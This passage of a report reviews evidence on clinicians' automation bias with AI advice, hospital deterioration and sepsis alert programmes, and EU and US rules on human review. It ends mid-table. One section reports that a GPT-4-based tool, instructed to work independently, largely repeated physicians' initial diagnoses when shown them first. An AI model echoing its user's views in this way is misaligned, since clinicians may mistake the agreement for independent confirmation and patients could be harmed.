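No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so a second look may account for part of the gain. GPT-4 also received a written description of a subtle change in the heart tracing, which the physicians had to spot themselves. More worryingly, when the researchers gave ChatGPT the same case in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test. Physicians who trusted that answer would have made the most common mistake or failed to correct it.

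### Ignoring good advice

Clinicians can also go wrong by rejecting advice that would have helped them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. The physicians would apparently have done much better by copying the model's answers.

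The researchers suggest that the physicians may have asked the model poor questions, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial did not test these explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that some advice is much harder to check than other advice. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a scan in seconds, but a physician checking a proposed diagnosis has to do almost as much reasoning as for a new one. This is also a hypothesis, but it would explain why doctors may both accept bad diagnoses and reject good ones.

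*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial with the same cases, in which physicians made better use of the advice. The system was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the physician's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis. The 70 physicians scored 82% to 85% with this system and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the physicians who used it.

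### Recording a judgement first

One proposed remedy for automation bias is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the advice, so they can compare the two. Everett and colleagues tested both orders. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

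Having physicians answer before they see the advice is meant to protect patients when the advice is bad. The trial hardly tested that, because the researchers planted no errors. If the advice is mostly good, any arrangement that makes physicians follow it more closely will look better. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the advice and fell in 12.

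In the trial, asking the physician first also unexpectedly influenced the AI, although its instructions were to analyse each case independently. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. A physician might take this agreement as confirmation when the AI was partly repeating the physician's own ideas. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore withhold the clinician's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own.

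### Withholding advice or showing doubt

A tool could also give advice only when its confidence is high. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite work in which selectively withholding recommendations reduced automation bias, but they give no figures.

Whether withholding a tool's least certain answers improves accuracy depends on how well clinicians judge those cases. Suppose a tool is right on 90 of 100 cases and withholds its 20 least certain answers, 14 of which are right. A clinician who follows its advice on the other 80 cases is right on 76 of them. If she gets 16 of the 20 withheld cases right, the total rises to 92. But cases that are hard for the tool may also be hard for her, and if she gets only 12 right, the total falls to 88.

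The method also works only if the tool is less confident when it is wrong. The model that associated old age with pneumonia gave old people a high probability of the disease, so a confidence check might have let those errors through. The interface would also need to show clearly when the tool had withheld its advice, or clinicians might take the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong.

If a tool shows how uncertain its advice is, clinicians still get the advice but can see when to check it. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that Dratsch recommended showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system produces its outputs, and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

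In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about an AI's accuracy helps physicians when some of its advice is wrong. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with serious errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

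This is the most direct evidence for any of the remedies, because it comes from a randomised trial with wrong advice. But the trial gave the two warnings together, so it is unclear which one helped. The traffic light was also automated advice. Three other models may easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but language models are trained on similar text and may make the same mistakes on their own. The light could then be green beside a wrong diagnosis, and physicians might trust that diagnosis more.

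### Training and explanations

The evidence for training is weaker. The 20-hour course in Pakistan did not prevent automation bias, but every physician in that trial had taken it, so it may have reduced the bias. A more practical approach is to let clinicians practise with planted errors and tell them afterwards what they missed. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, with a lecture on AI's limitations and a web application that includes a chatbot. Evidence that such exercises help students would not show that they protect patients years later.

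The radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues had the opposite kind of practice, ten correct suggestions in a row, which encouraged them to trust the system. Practice with many errors might make clinicians too suspicious. If a tool is right 90% of the time, a one-point rise in the percentage of good advice rejected cancels the benefit of a nine-point rise in the percentage of bad advice rejected. Any trial of such training therefore needs to measure how often clinicians reject good advice as well as bad.

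Explanations have been tested more than most of these remedies, with disappointing results. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, AI advice strongly influenced the doses that 86 intensive-care doctors chose, but adding a simple list of the most important inputs did not increase its influence. How useful the doctors found the explanations was unrelated to whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not significant.

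### Rare errors and real patients

These experiments contain far more bad advice than a hospital would tolerate from a tool. About a third of the suggestions were wrong in the mammography and intensive-care experiments, and half were wrong in the trials with planted ChatGPT errors. With only a few dozen clinicians, researchers need high error rates to measure how clinicians respond to errors.

A better tool would do less total damage. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the very experienced radiologists' overall accuracy was about 71%. If they responded in the same way to a tool that was wrong 5% of the time, their accuracy would be about 80%. But a radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions may check the next one less carefully, so each error could be more likely to go unnoticed.

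Written cases and simulations also differ from practice in ways that could skew the results in either direction. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, an online experiment, notes that its participants knew their answers would not affect a real patient, which may have changed how much they relied on the advice. Doctors responsible for real patients might be more careful. But the physicians in the intensive-care simulation had no other patients waiting and no interruptions, so doctors on a busy ward might catch fewer errors.

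Evidence from practice is more favourable, at least for breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Radiologists may well have followed some wrong advice, but AI support still raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

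Clinicians' own skills may also change after months of using a tool, which a short experiment cannot detect. The same review describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. When they worked without AI, they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their centres introduced AI detection and 22.4% in the three months after. Because the study compared different periods, changes in the patients or the season may explain some of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, the clinician who is right on 80 cases today may be right on fewer next year, and so less able to recognise bad advice.

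For language models, the closest equivalent comes from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters (7.8%), a much lower rate than in the experiments. Clinicians kept about two in five of these recommendations out of the final notes, but 67 appeared there. In 118 encounters, the reviewers found that an existing risk had been fully mitigated. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events related to the tool. Harmful and helpful advice may have roughly cancelled out, or most of the advice may have made little difference to patients' health two weeks later.

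## Deterioration alerts answered by a response team

In most of those experiments, a single clinician had to judge a tool's advice while also diagnosing the patient. Some American hospitals instead make answering alerts a separate job. They build on the rapid-response team, a small group with critical-care skills that goes to any ward patient who suddenly gets worse. Normally a ward nurse has to notice the problem and call the team. Hospitals with deterioration alerts also use software that checks every ward patient's record and starts the process when a score passes a threshold.

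Two large health systems have reported fewer deaths after introducing deterioration alerts answered by a response team. A third group of hospitals reported fewer deaths when the treating clinicians promptly confirmed a sepsis alert. The three results come from very different comparisons.

### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which owns 21 hospitals, uses a score called the Advance Alert Monitor. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a logistic regression fitted to 649,418 hospitalisations between 2010 and 2013. It predicts unplanned transfer to intensive care, or death on the ward, among patients who want resuscitation if their heart stops. The software recalculates the score every hour and raises an alert when the risk over the next 12 hours reaches 8%.

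The alert then passes through several people:

1. A specially trained nurse at a remote centre sees it and reviews the patient's record. Ward staff never see the score, because Kaiser wanted to spare them alert fatigue.
2. If the patient needs attention, the remote nurse contacts the response nurse at the hospital, who carries out a structured assessment and calls the patient's physician.
3. The physician can start a rescue protocol, which may include a move to intensive care, or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both.
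4. The remote nurse keeps following the patient and checks that the hospital meets the programme's standards.

The score is meant to give 12 hours' warning, so nobody has to respond within minutes. The software does not score patients who are already in intensive care or have chosen comfort care only.

The score has modest accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.82. At the alert threshold, it flags 49% of the patients who deteriorate and produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

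### What the staggered rollout adds

After a pilot at two hospitals, Kaiser introduced the programme at the other 19 between August 2016 and January 2019. The researchers calculated scores from stored records for the whole period, so they could identify patients who would have triggered an alert at hospitals that did not yet have the programme. Of the patients at hospitals with the programme, 15.8% died within 30 days of the alert, compared with 20.4% of patients at hospitals without it, counted from when the alert would have occurred.

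A plain comparison of before and after would be weak evidence, because hospital deaths often fall for other reasons. Escobar and colleagues cite a study of 292 Australian hospitals in which mortality was already falling before a rapid-response system arrived, and the trend continued afterwards. Staggering the start helps to separate the two. In January 2018, for example, seven of the 19 hospitals had the programme and 12 did not, so a mild winter or a new treatment should have affected both groups. In simplified form, the analysis used

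log(risk of death) = hospital + calendar trend + β × programme + patient characteristics.

The hospital term adjusts for lasting differences between hospitals, and the calendar trend adjusts for changes that affect all of them. β is the effect of having the programme after both adjustments. The estimate of e^β was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90), a 16% lower risk of death. This is about three deaths avoided per 1,000 patients admitted to the wards, most of whom never triggered an alert.

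Patients who stayed below the threshold provide a second check. The programme sent nobody to see them, so a large fall in their deaths would suggest that something other than the programme was reducing deaths. The table gives adjusted ratios comparing outcomes with and without the programme. For discharge, a ratio above 1 means that patients left hospital sooner with the programme.

| | Patients who reached the threshold | Patients who did not |
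|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| Intensive care within 30 days | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) | 0.94 (0.89–0.99) |
| Rate of discharge | 1.07 (1.03–1.11) | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) |

Deaths fell by only 3% among patients below the threshold. Even if other improvements caused all of that reduction and helped the sicker patients equally, a reduction of about 13% would remain among the sicker patients (0.84 / 0.97 = 0.87). The result for intensive care is less convincing, because admissions fell almost as much among patients whom the programme did not target. Those patients also stayed in hospital very slightly longer, which might be because staff gave more of their attention to others.

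Kaiser drew lots for the order of the first three hospitals but set the order of the rest for operational and geographic reasons, so the rollout was not a randomised trial. Each hospital received the score, the training, the response nurses and the palliative care procedures together, so the study measures their combined effect. The researchers looked for steps that might have saved lives but found no clinically significant differences in vital-sign checks, treatments or decisions about resuscitation. They acknowledge that a broad change in the hospitals' culture could explain the result.

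### Promptly confirmed TREWS alerts

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a machine-learning alert for sepsis developed at Johns Hopkins. The clinicians treating the patient, rather than remote nurses, have to evaluate each alert and confirm or dismiss it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, which draws on interviews with 20 TREWS users, describes a 285-bed hospital where TREWS replaced a simpler alert. The old alert appeared whenever a patient met at least two criteria for inflammation and one for organ dysfunction.

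Researchers monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and focused on 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, after adjustment for the patient's condition. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the relative reduction as 18.7% but cautions that alerts may take longest to confirm where the team is small or overwhelmed, and that patients there might do worse with or without an alert.

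An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis arrive on quiet shifts and 1,000 equally ill patients arrive on busy ones. Care is generally worse when staff are busy, so 12% of patients die on quiet shifts and 18% on busy shifts. Staff promptly confirm 80% of alerts on quiet shifts and 40% on busy ones, but prompt confirmation itself does not benefit the patient.

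| Deaths | Quiet shifts | Busy shifts | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert confirmed promptly | 96 of 800 | 72 of 400 | 168 of 1,200 (14.0%) |
| Alert not confirmed promptly | 24 of 200 | 108 of 600 | 132 of 800 (16.5%) |

Prompt confirmation appears to reduce mortality by 2.5 percentage points, not far from the TREWS result. Adjusting for illness on arrival would not correct this estimate, because the two groups were equally ill, so an analyst would need to know how busy each shift was.

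Differences in illness can also distort the comparison in either direction. Clinicians probably confirm the most obvious cases of sepsis first, which will make prompt confirmation look better than it is if those cases are also the easiest to treat, and worse if they are the sickest. In addition, a patient who dies two hours after an unanswered alert can only count as a late case, even if someone would have answered the alert soon afterwards.

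The researchers call the result an association, and one of them, Roy Adams, told Freethink that the team had tried to control for as many factors as possible. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a trial that showed reduced sepsis mortality. That is too strong, because nobody assigned patients to prompt or late responses. At best, the analysis shows that answering the alert quickly matters. It does not show whether a hospital saves lives by installing TREWS, because it had no comparison group without the system.

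### Messages to response teams at 11 hospitals

RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, announced the results of a study by Thomas Nahass and colleagues in *NEJM AI*. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals that use the Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts general deterioration rather than sepsis.

The index scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes three bands: green below 30, yellow from 30 to 59 and red above 60. A red score immediately sends a notification to the on-duty response team's phones. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the message includes the main reason for the alert. The team then assesses the patient and decides whether the patient needs more treatment. The software sends no message if the patient is already receiving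 intensive care or comfort care, or has had a rapid-response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

After the system went live, the share of high-risk hospital stays with a response-team call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The share of these patients who died in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6% (adjusted odds ratio 0.82).

Pennic treats the adjusted odds ratio of 0.82 as an 18% reduction in mortality, but odds and risks differ when deaths are common. The unadjusted odds ratio is (0.186 / 0.814) / (0.231 / 0.769), or 0.76. Adjustment moved it closer to 1, which suggests that the later patients were somewhat less likely to die even without the programme. Applying the adjusted ratio to the original mortality of 23.1% gives about 19.8%. On that rough calculation, the programme accounts for 3.3 points of the 4.5-point fall in mortality,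 a relative reduction of about 14%.

The response team's extra visits alone are unlikely to explain even that much. The team was called during about 12 more of every 100 high-risk stays, so it would have had to prevent one death for every three or four extra calls. The alerts may also have brought the team sooner to patients it would have visited anyway. The health system credits a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the team.

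AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a 2024 news item from an American association of nurse leaders, reports that the health system also introduced a sepsis alert and a process for reviewing deaths at around the same time. Either could have saved some of the same patients. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from that of the deterioration alert, so Pennic's claim that the study "proved" the effect of the messages is unjustified.

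### Patients on either side of a threshold

Kaiser's patients below the threshold were on average much healthier than those above it. A sharper comparison uses only patients close to the line. Someone whose score reaches 65 is probably about as ill as someone whose score reaches 64, but if the threshold is 65, only the first triggers an alert. The effect of the alert is then approximately

average outcome just above the threshold − average outcome just below it.

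*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) evaluated alerts based on the Epic index at Stanford Hospital, using data on 9,938 patients from 2021 and 2022. It used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above and just below a cutoff. When a patient's score reached 65, their nurse and physician received an alert and had to meet and work through a checklist together. The alert reduced the combined rate of response-team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points.

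The design handles hospital-wide changes well, because a new sepsis programme or a mild winter should affect patients at 64 and 66 alike. But it estimates the effect only for patients near the threshold, who may benefit more or less than those with scores of 90. A score that changes every 15 minutes also complicates the comparison. A patient at 64 who deteriorates soon passes 65 and receives an alert, so the patients who remain just below 65 are partly those who recovered without one, which could hide some of the benefit.

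Response-team calls are harder to interpret than deaths. Stanford counted a call as a bad outcome, while at RWJBarnabas more calls were a sign that the programme was working. If the meeting between nurse and physician made a call unnecessary, Stanford's rate of bad outcomes would fall without any patient recovering faster.

Response-team calls also make the index's accuracy harder to measure. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* lists these calls among the events that the index predicts. When an alert goes straight to the team and the team comes, the prediction counts as correct whether or not the patient was getting worse. A hospital should therefore exclude these calls when it measures the accuracy of an index already in use.

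### Randomised trials

Trials that assign alerts at random avoid most of these problems, and their results are mixed. Escobar and colleagues cite a 2014 trial in which Kollef and colleagues sent automated alerts to a rapid-response team for some patients and withheld them for others. Patients whose alerts were sent left hospital sooner, but they were no less likely to die or to need intensive care. The trial was much smaller than the Kaiser study and could have missed an effect of the size Kaiser reported.

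A later trial had a better result. According to NEJM Journal Watch, researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to work with or without a warning system that analyses nurses' documentation as they enter it. Among about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, a difference of four deaths per 1,000 patients. Kaiser's estimate of three per 1,000 is similar, although it counts deaths within 30 days instead of deaths in hospital.

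This system learned from nurses' patterns of observation, which may be an advantage. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check on them more often, and the alert could bring that concern to a doctor who has not yet noticed anything wrong. Learning from clinicians' behaviour was a weakness in Epic's first sepsis model, which often alerted doctors to a disease they were already treating.

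There is much less evidence on how sepsis alerts affect patients' outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review of emergency care, found that only three of 11 studies had measured what happened after hospitals started using the alerts. One was a cluster-randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. Faster antibiotics could plausibly reduce deaths, but this result measures treatment, so hospitals cannot assume that survival improves by a similar amount.

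### Why a modest score can be enough

An alert can also fail because staff don't respond to it. Escobar and colleagues describe a study by Bedoya and colleagues of an automated version of the National Early Warning Score, a points score based on vital signs. The automated score produced so many alerts that clinicians became frustrated and ward nurses largely ignored it. Deaths and admissions to intensive care did not change.

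Kaiser and RWJBarnabas both made specific people responsible for responding to alerts, and both tested their arrangements before introducing them widely. Kaiser's pilot hospitals showed scores to ward clinicians every six hours, and Kaiser later switched to hourly scores that only the remote nurses saw. RWJBarnabas began at one hospital in 2023 and then tried three more with different kinds of response team.

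With such an arrangement, a score can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. At Stanford's threshold of 65, the Epic index had a PPV and a sensitivity of only about 20% in local tests. Suppose a trained nurse reviews 100 alerts with that PPV, so that 20 patients are really deteriorating. She passes on 18 of the 20, and 20 of the 80 false alarms. In general,

PPV after review = (PPV × s) / (PPV × s + (1 − PPV) × f),

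where s is the share of correct alerts that she passes on and f the share of false ones. The result is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.20), or 47%. The bedside team visits 38 patients instead of 100, and nearly half of them need help.

The first response is also quick and almost harmless. At Kaiser's threshold of 8%, about 11 or 12 patients with that score will not deteriorate for each one who does. That ratio would be unacceptable for surgery, but here a false alarm takes only the time a nurse needs to read a record. The alert also does not specify a treatment. Automation bias is probably less dangerous when the next step is to examine the patient than when it is to accept a dose or a diagnosis. If the nurse wrongly rejects an alert, ward staff can still call the team.

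The remote nurse still reviews only the patients who trigger an alert. If Kaiser's score flags 49% of deteriorating patients and the nurse forwards nine in ten of those correct alerts, the programme reaches about 44% of deteriorating patients.

### The staff behind the alerts

Kaiser's response nurses are on duty around the clock and have no patients of their own. Covering one post takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 nurses working 40 hours each, before holidays and sick leave. Across 21 hospitals that comes to about 88 full-time nurses, although some of the posts may have existed already.

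The remote centre is easier to share. About 44,000 hospitalisations reached the threshold during the three and a half years of the study, or roughly 34 first alerts a day across 19 hospitals. That is fewer than two a day per hospital, too few for any single hospital to justify a nurse dedicated to handling them. Escobar and colleagues warn that the arrangement may not be feasible for many hospitals.

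A smaller hospital can send alerts straight to its response team, as RWJBarnabas does, but the team then has to handle the false alarms itself. Silencing repeat alerts reduces the work. DIHI, Duke University's institute for health innovation, describes a system that updates its predictions every 20 minutes and pages staff when a patient's risk passes a threshold, then silences further pages about that patient for six hours. As with sepsis alerts, the six-hour pause can silence a later, more urgent warning. If the response nurse also has patients on a ward, every visit takes her away from them.

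None of the studies separates the benefit of the score from the benefit of the response team. Escobar and colleagues want future research to measure how much the model and the rescue and palliative care procedures each contribute. A trial could give every hospital the same response nurse staffing and randomly assign half of the hospitals an automated score. The others would rely on ordinary calls and a score that nurses add up by hand. If deaths fell equally in both groups, a hospital with a limited budget would do better to hire the nurses first.

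## Laws that make human review a condition

Kaiser Permanente chose to have a nurse check every deterioration alert before ward staff heard about it. Such a check now also has legal consequences in Europe and the United States. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of tools it classes as high-risk, and European data-protection law restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone. US law exempts some software from medical device regulation if a health professional can check the basis of its advice.

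### Emergency triage under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides most duties between the provider, who develops a tool and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. For a triage tool, the deployer is normally the hospital. Annex III of the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use in point 5(d). The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, classes software that prioritises emergency-department patients as high-risk if it performs no clinical assessment or diagnosis. Software that does diagnose is normally a medical device. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* explains that such products are also high-risk, under a separate rule, if they need independent assessment before sale.

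A listed tool is still high-risk when a person makes the final decision. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that flags life-threatening calls in an emergency queue, where the call-taker decides what to do. A tool that only shows rescuers the locations and body temperatures of casualties is exempt because it does not rank them. Software that a local authority uses to allocate scarce home-care hours is also high-risk, so a public body that used something like the American care-management score would probably fall under the Act. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, reports that under the draft guidelines one listed module makes the entire system high-risk, so vendors cannot avoid the rules by putting a triage module inside a larger product.

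Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the tool will be used. Providers must also state what they assume the data measure and look for biases, especially where a tool's outputs influence its later inputs. These duties address several faults in the earlier cases, including the use of cost as a proxy for illness and the feedback from alerts into records. But Article 10 sets no minimum accuracy and does not require local retraining. Representative data can also mislead, as the pneumonia records did when they correctly showed that few patients with asthma died.

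Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk tools so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a tool must be able to:

- understand its capabilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
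- stop the tool safely.

Article 14 requires the provider to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, but not to show that they resist it. Even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did not always resist it. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, so a single nurse can oversee a triage tool.

Article 26 requires a hospital to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). The quoted phrase does not mention time, which a nurse with a full waiting room may lack more than training. The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool, keep logs and report serious incidents. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

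It is hard to tell whether a hospital has complied with a law requiring human review. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when a reviewer understands a tool well enough. Measuring effectiveness directly takes a lot of data. Suppose nurses reject about 80% of a tool's wrong suggestions. To estimate that share to within ten percentage points either way, a hospital needs roughly 60 wrong suggestions. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, the hospital has to collect about 1,200 cases and establish the right answer in each.

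Most of these duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them that summer. Validaitor, a compliance company, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for emergency triage and the other Annex III uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. Hospitals may need the extra time, since Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU-commissioned study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

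### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, but if such a decision uses health data, it generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Hospitals therefore have a strong reason to keep a person involved.

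This right could become worthless if a reviewer merely signs off the computer's answer. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice considered a similar problem in a case where a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, even though the lender makes the final decision.

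The case concerned credit, so its effect on hospitals is uncertain. Suppose a hospital sends emergency patients home whenever their risk score is below 2%, and a doctor signs the forms without examining anyone. A court could well conclude that the score had determined the decision. It would be less likely to conclude this about an alert that calls a nurse to the bedside, because she collects new information and can reach a different conclusion.

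The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act relaxed the restrictions on many automated decisions but kept tighter ones for health data. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, though ministers can make regulations on what counts. A nurse who accepted every suggestion within two seconds would show little meaningful involvement. But a high acceptance rate doesn't prove there is a problem, because nurses should usually accept an accurate tool's suggestions.

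### The American exemption for advice that a professional can check

In the United States, the possibility of human review helps determine whether software is a medical device at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or test results.
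3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

In guidance published on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explained how it interprets the criteria. It recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by telling professionals in plain language what the tool is for, which inputs it uses, how it was built and on what data, and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected inputs for each patient.

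An example in the guidance shows how much detail FDA expects. A program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and the doctor has enough time to consider them. Its developer discloses training the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The program is still a device, because the doctor cannot find out exactly which inputs it used, how the cases were distributed among the sites or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

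Even full disclosure is not enough if the decision is urgent. FDA considers that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision probably has too little time to review the basis of the advice and is more prone to automation bias. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from blood pressure, smoking and similar information, but it will regulate the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

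FDA has moved this restriction on time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, as two of its officials, Faruq and Deoras, confirm in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA's overall approach is unchanged and that the agency has still not defined "time critical". A triage nurse has only minutes to choose a level, so a tool like TriageGO would probably count as time-critical. The closest example in the guidance is software that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major stroke centre, which FDA classes as a device.

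The exemption covers only software for professionals. Under the guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, and this would in principle include a consumer triage chatbot. FDA refers developers of such software to its older policies, one of which covers low-risk wellness products.

A tool regulated as a device can still be sold. Sepsis ImmunoScore, which calculates a risk score from up to 22 inputs in the patient's record, is one example. According to Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, the tool is intended for patients whom clinicians already suspect of having sepsis and for whom they have ordered a blood culture. This is a much narrower purpose than that of Epic's alert, which also scores patients whom nobody suspects of having sepsis. Clinicians should not use Sepsis ImmunoScore as the sole basis for a diagnosis.

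### Discrimination and disclosure

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the American health-insurance law of 2010, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule published in the Federal Register (2024) applied this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers paper triage flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

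In October 2025 a federal court vacated parts of the rule, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions. The section on decision tools is not among them, so it remains in force. It is less clear how strictly the government will enforce it. The American College of Radiology has pointed to changing policy priorities, the removal of online compliance resources and the reorganisation of the health department.

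The rule would have covered the care-management score trained on costs, because its inputs included age and sex. But race was not an input, so a hospital that checked only the inputs would not have found the racial bias.

Another federal rule, HTI-1, required developers of certified record software to disclose details about their predictive tools. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures, called "model cards", to nutrition labels in a letter about a proposal to abolish them. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies record software, has since abolished them in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule published on 28 October.

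The final rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 proposed. However, Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that it drops every disclosure requirement of this type and the requirement to manage the risks of predictive tools. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), developers may still have duties under customer contracts, FDA requirements and non-discrimination law.

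A hospital that wants to know where a tool's training data came from will therefore need a contract that requires the vendor to disclose it. The change may also make it harder to comply with Section 1557, because a hospital cannot check whether a tool uses age or race if the vendor keeps its inputs secret.

### The rules applied to one sepsis alert

Suppose a company sells the same sepsis alert to hospitals in Europe and the United States. The software estimates each patient's risk from age, vital signs and laboratory results, and messages a nurse when the risk passes a threshold. The nurse examines the patient, and a physician decides whether to give antibiotics.

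| Law | Does it regulate the alert? | Who must review it? | What must the reviewer be shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably, as a medical device, from August 2028 | Trained staff with authority to overrule it | Its capabilities and limits, and how to interpret, override and stop it |
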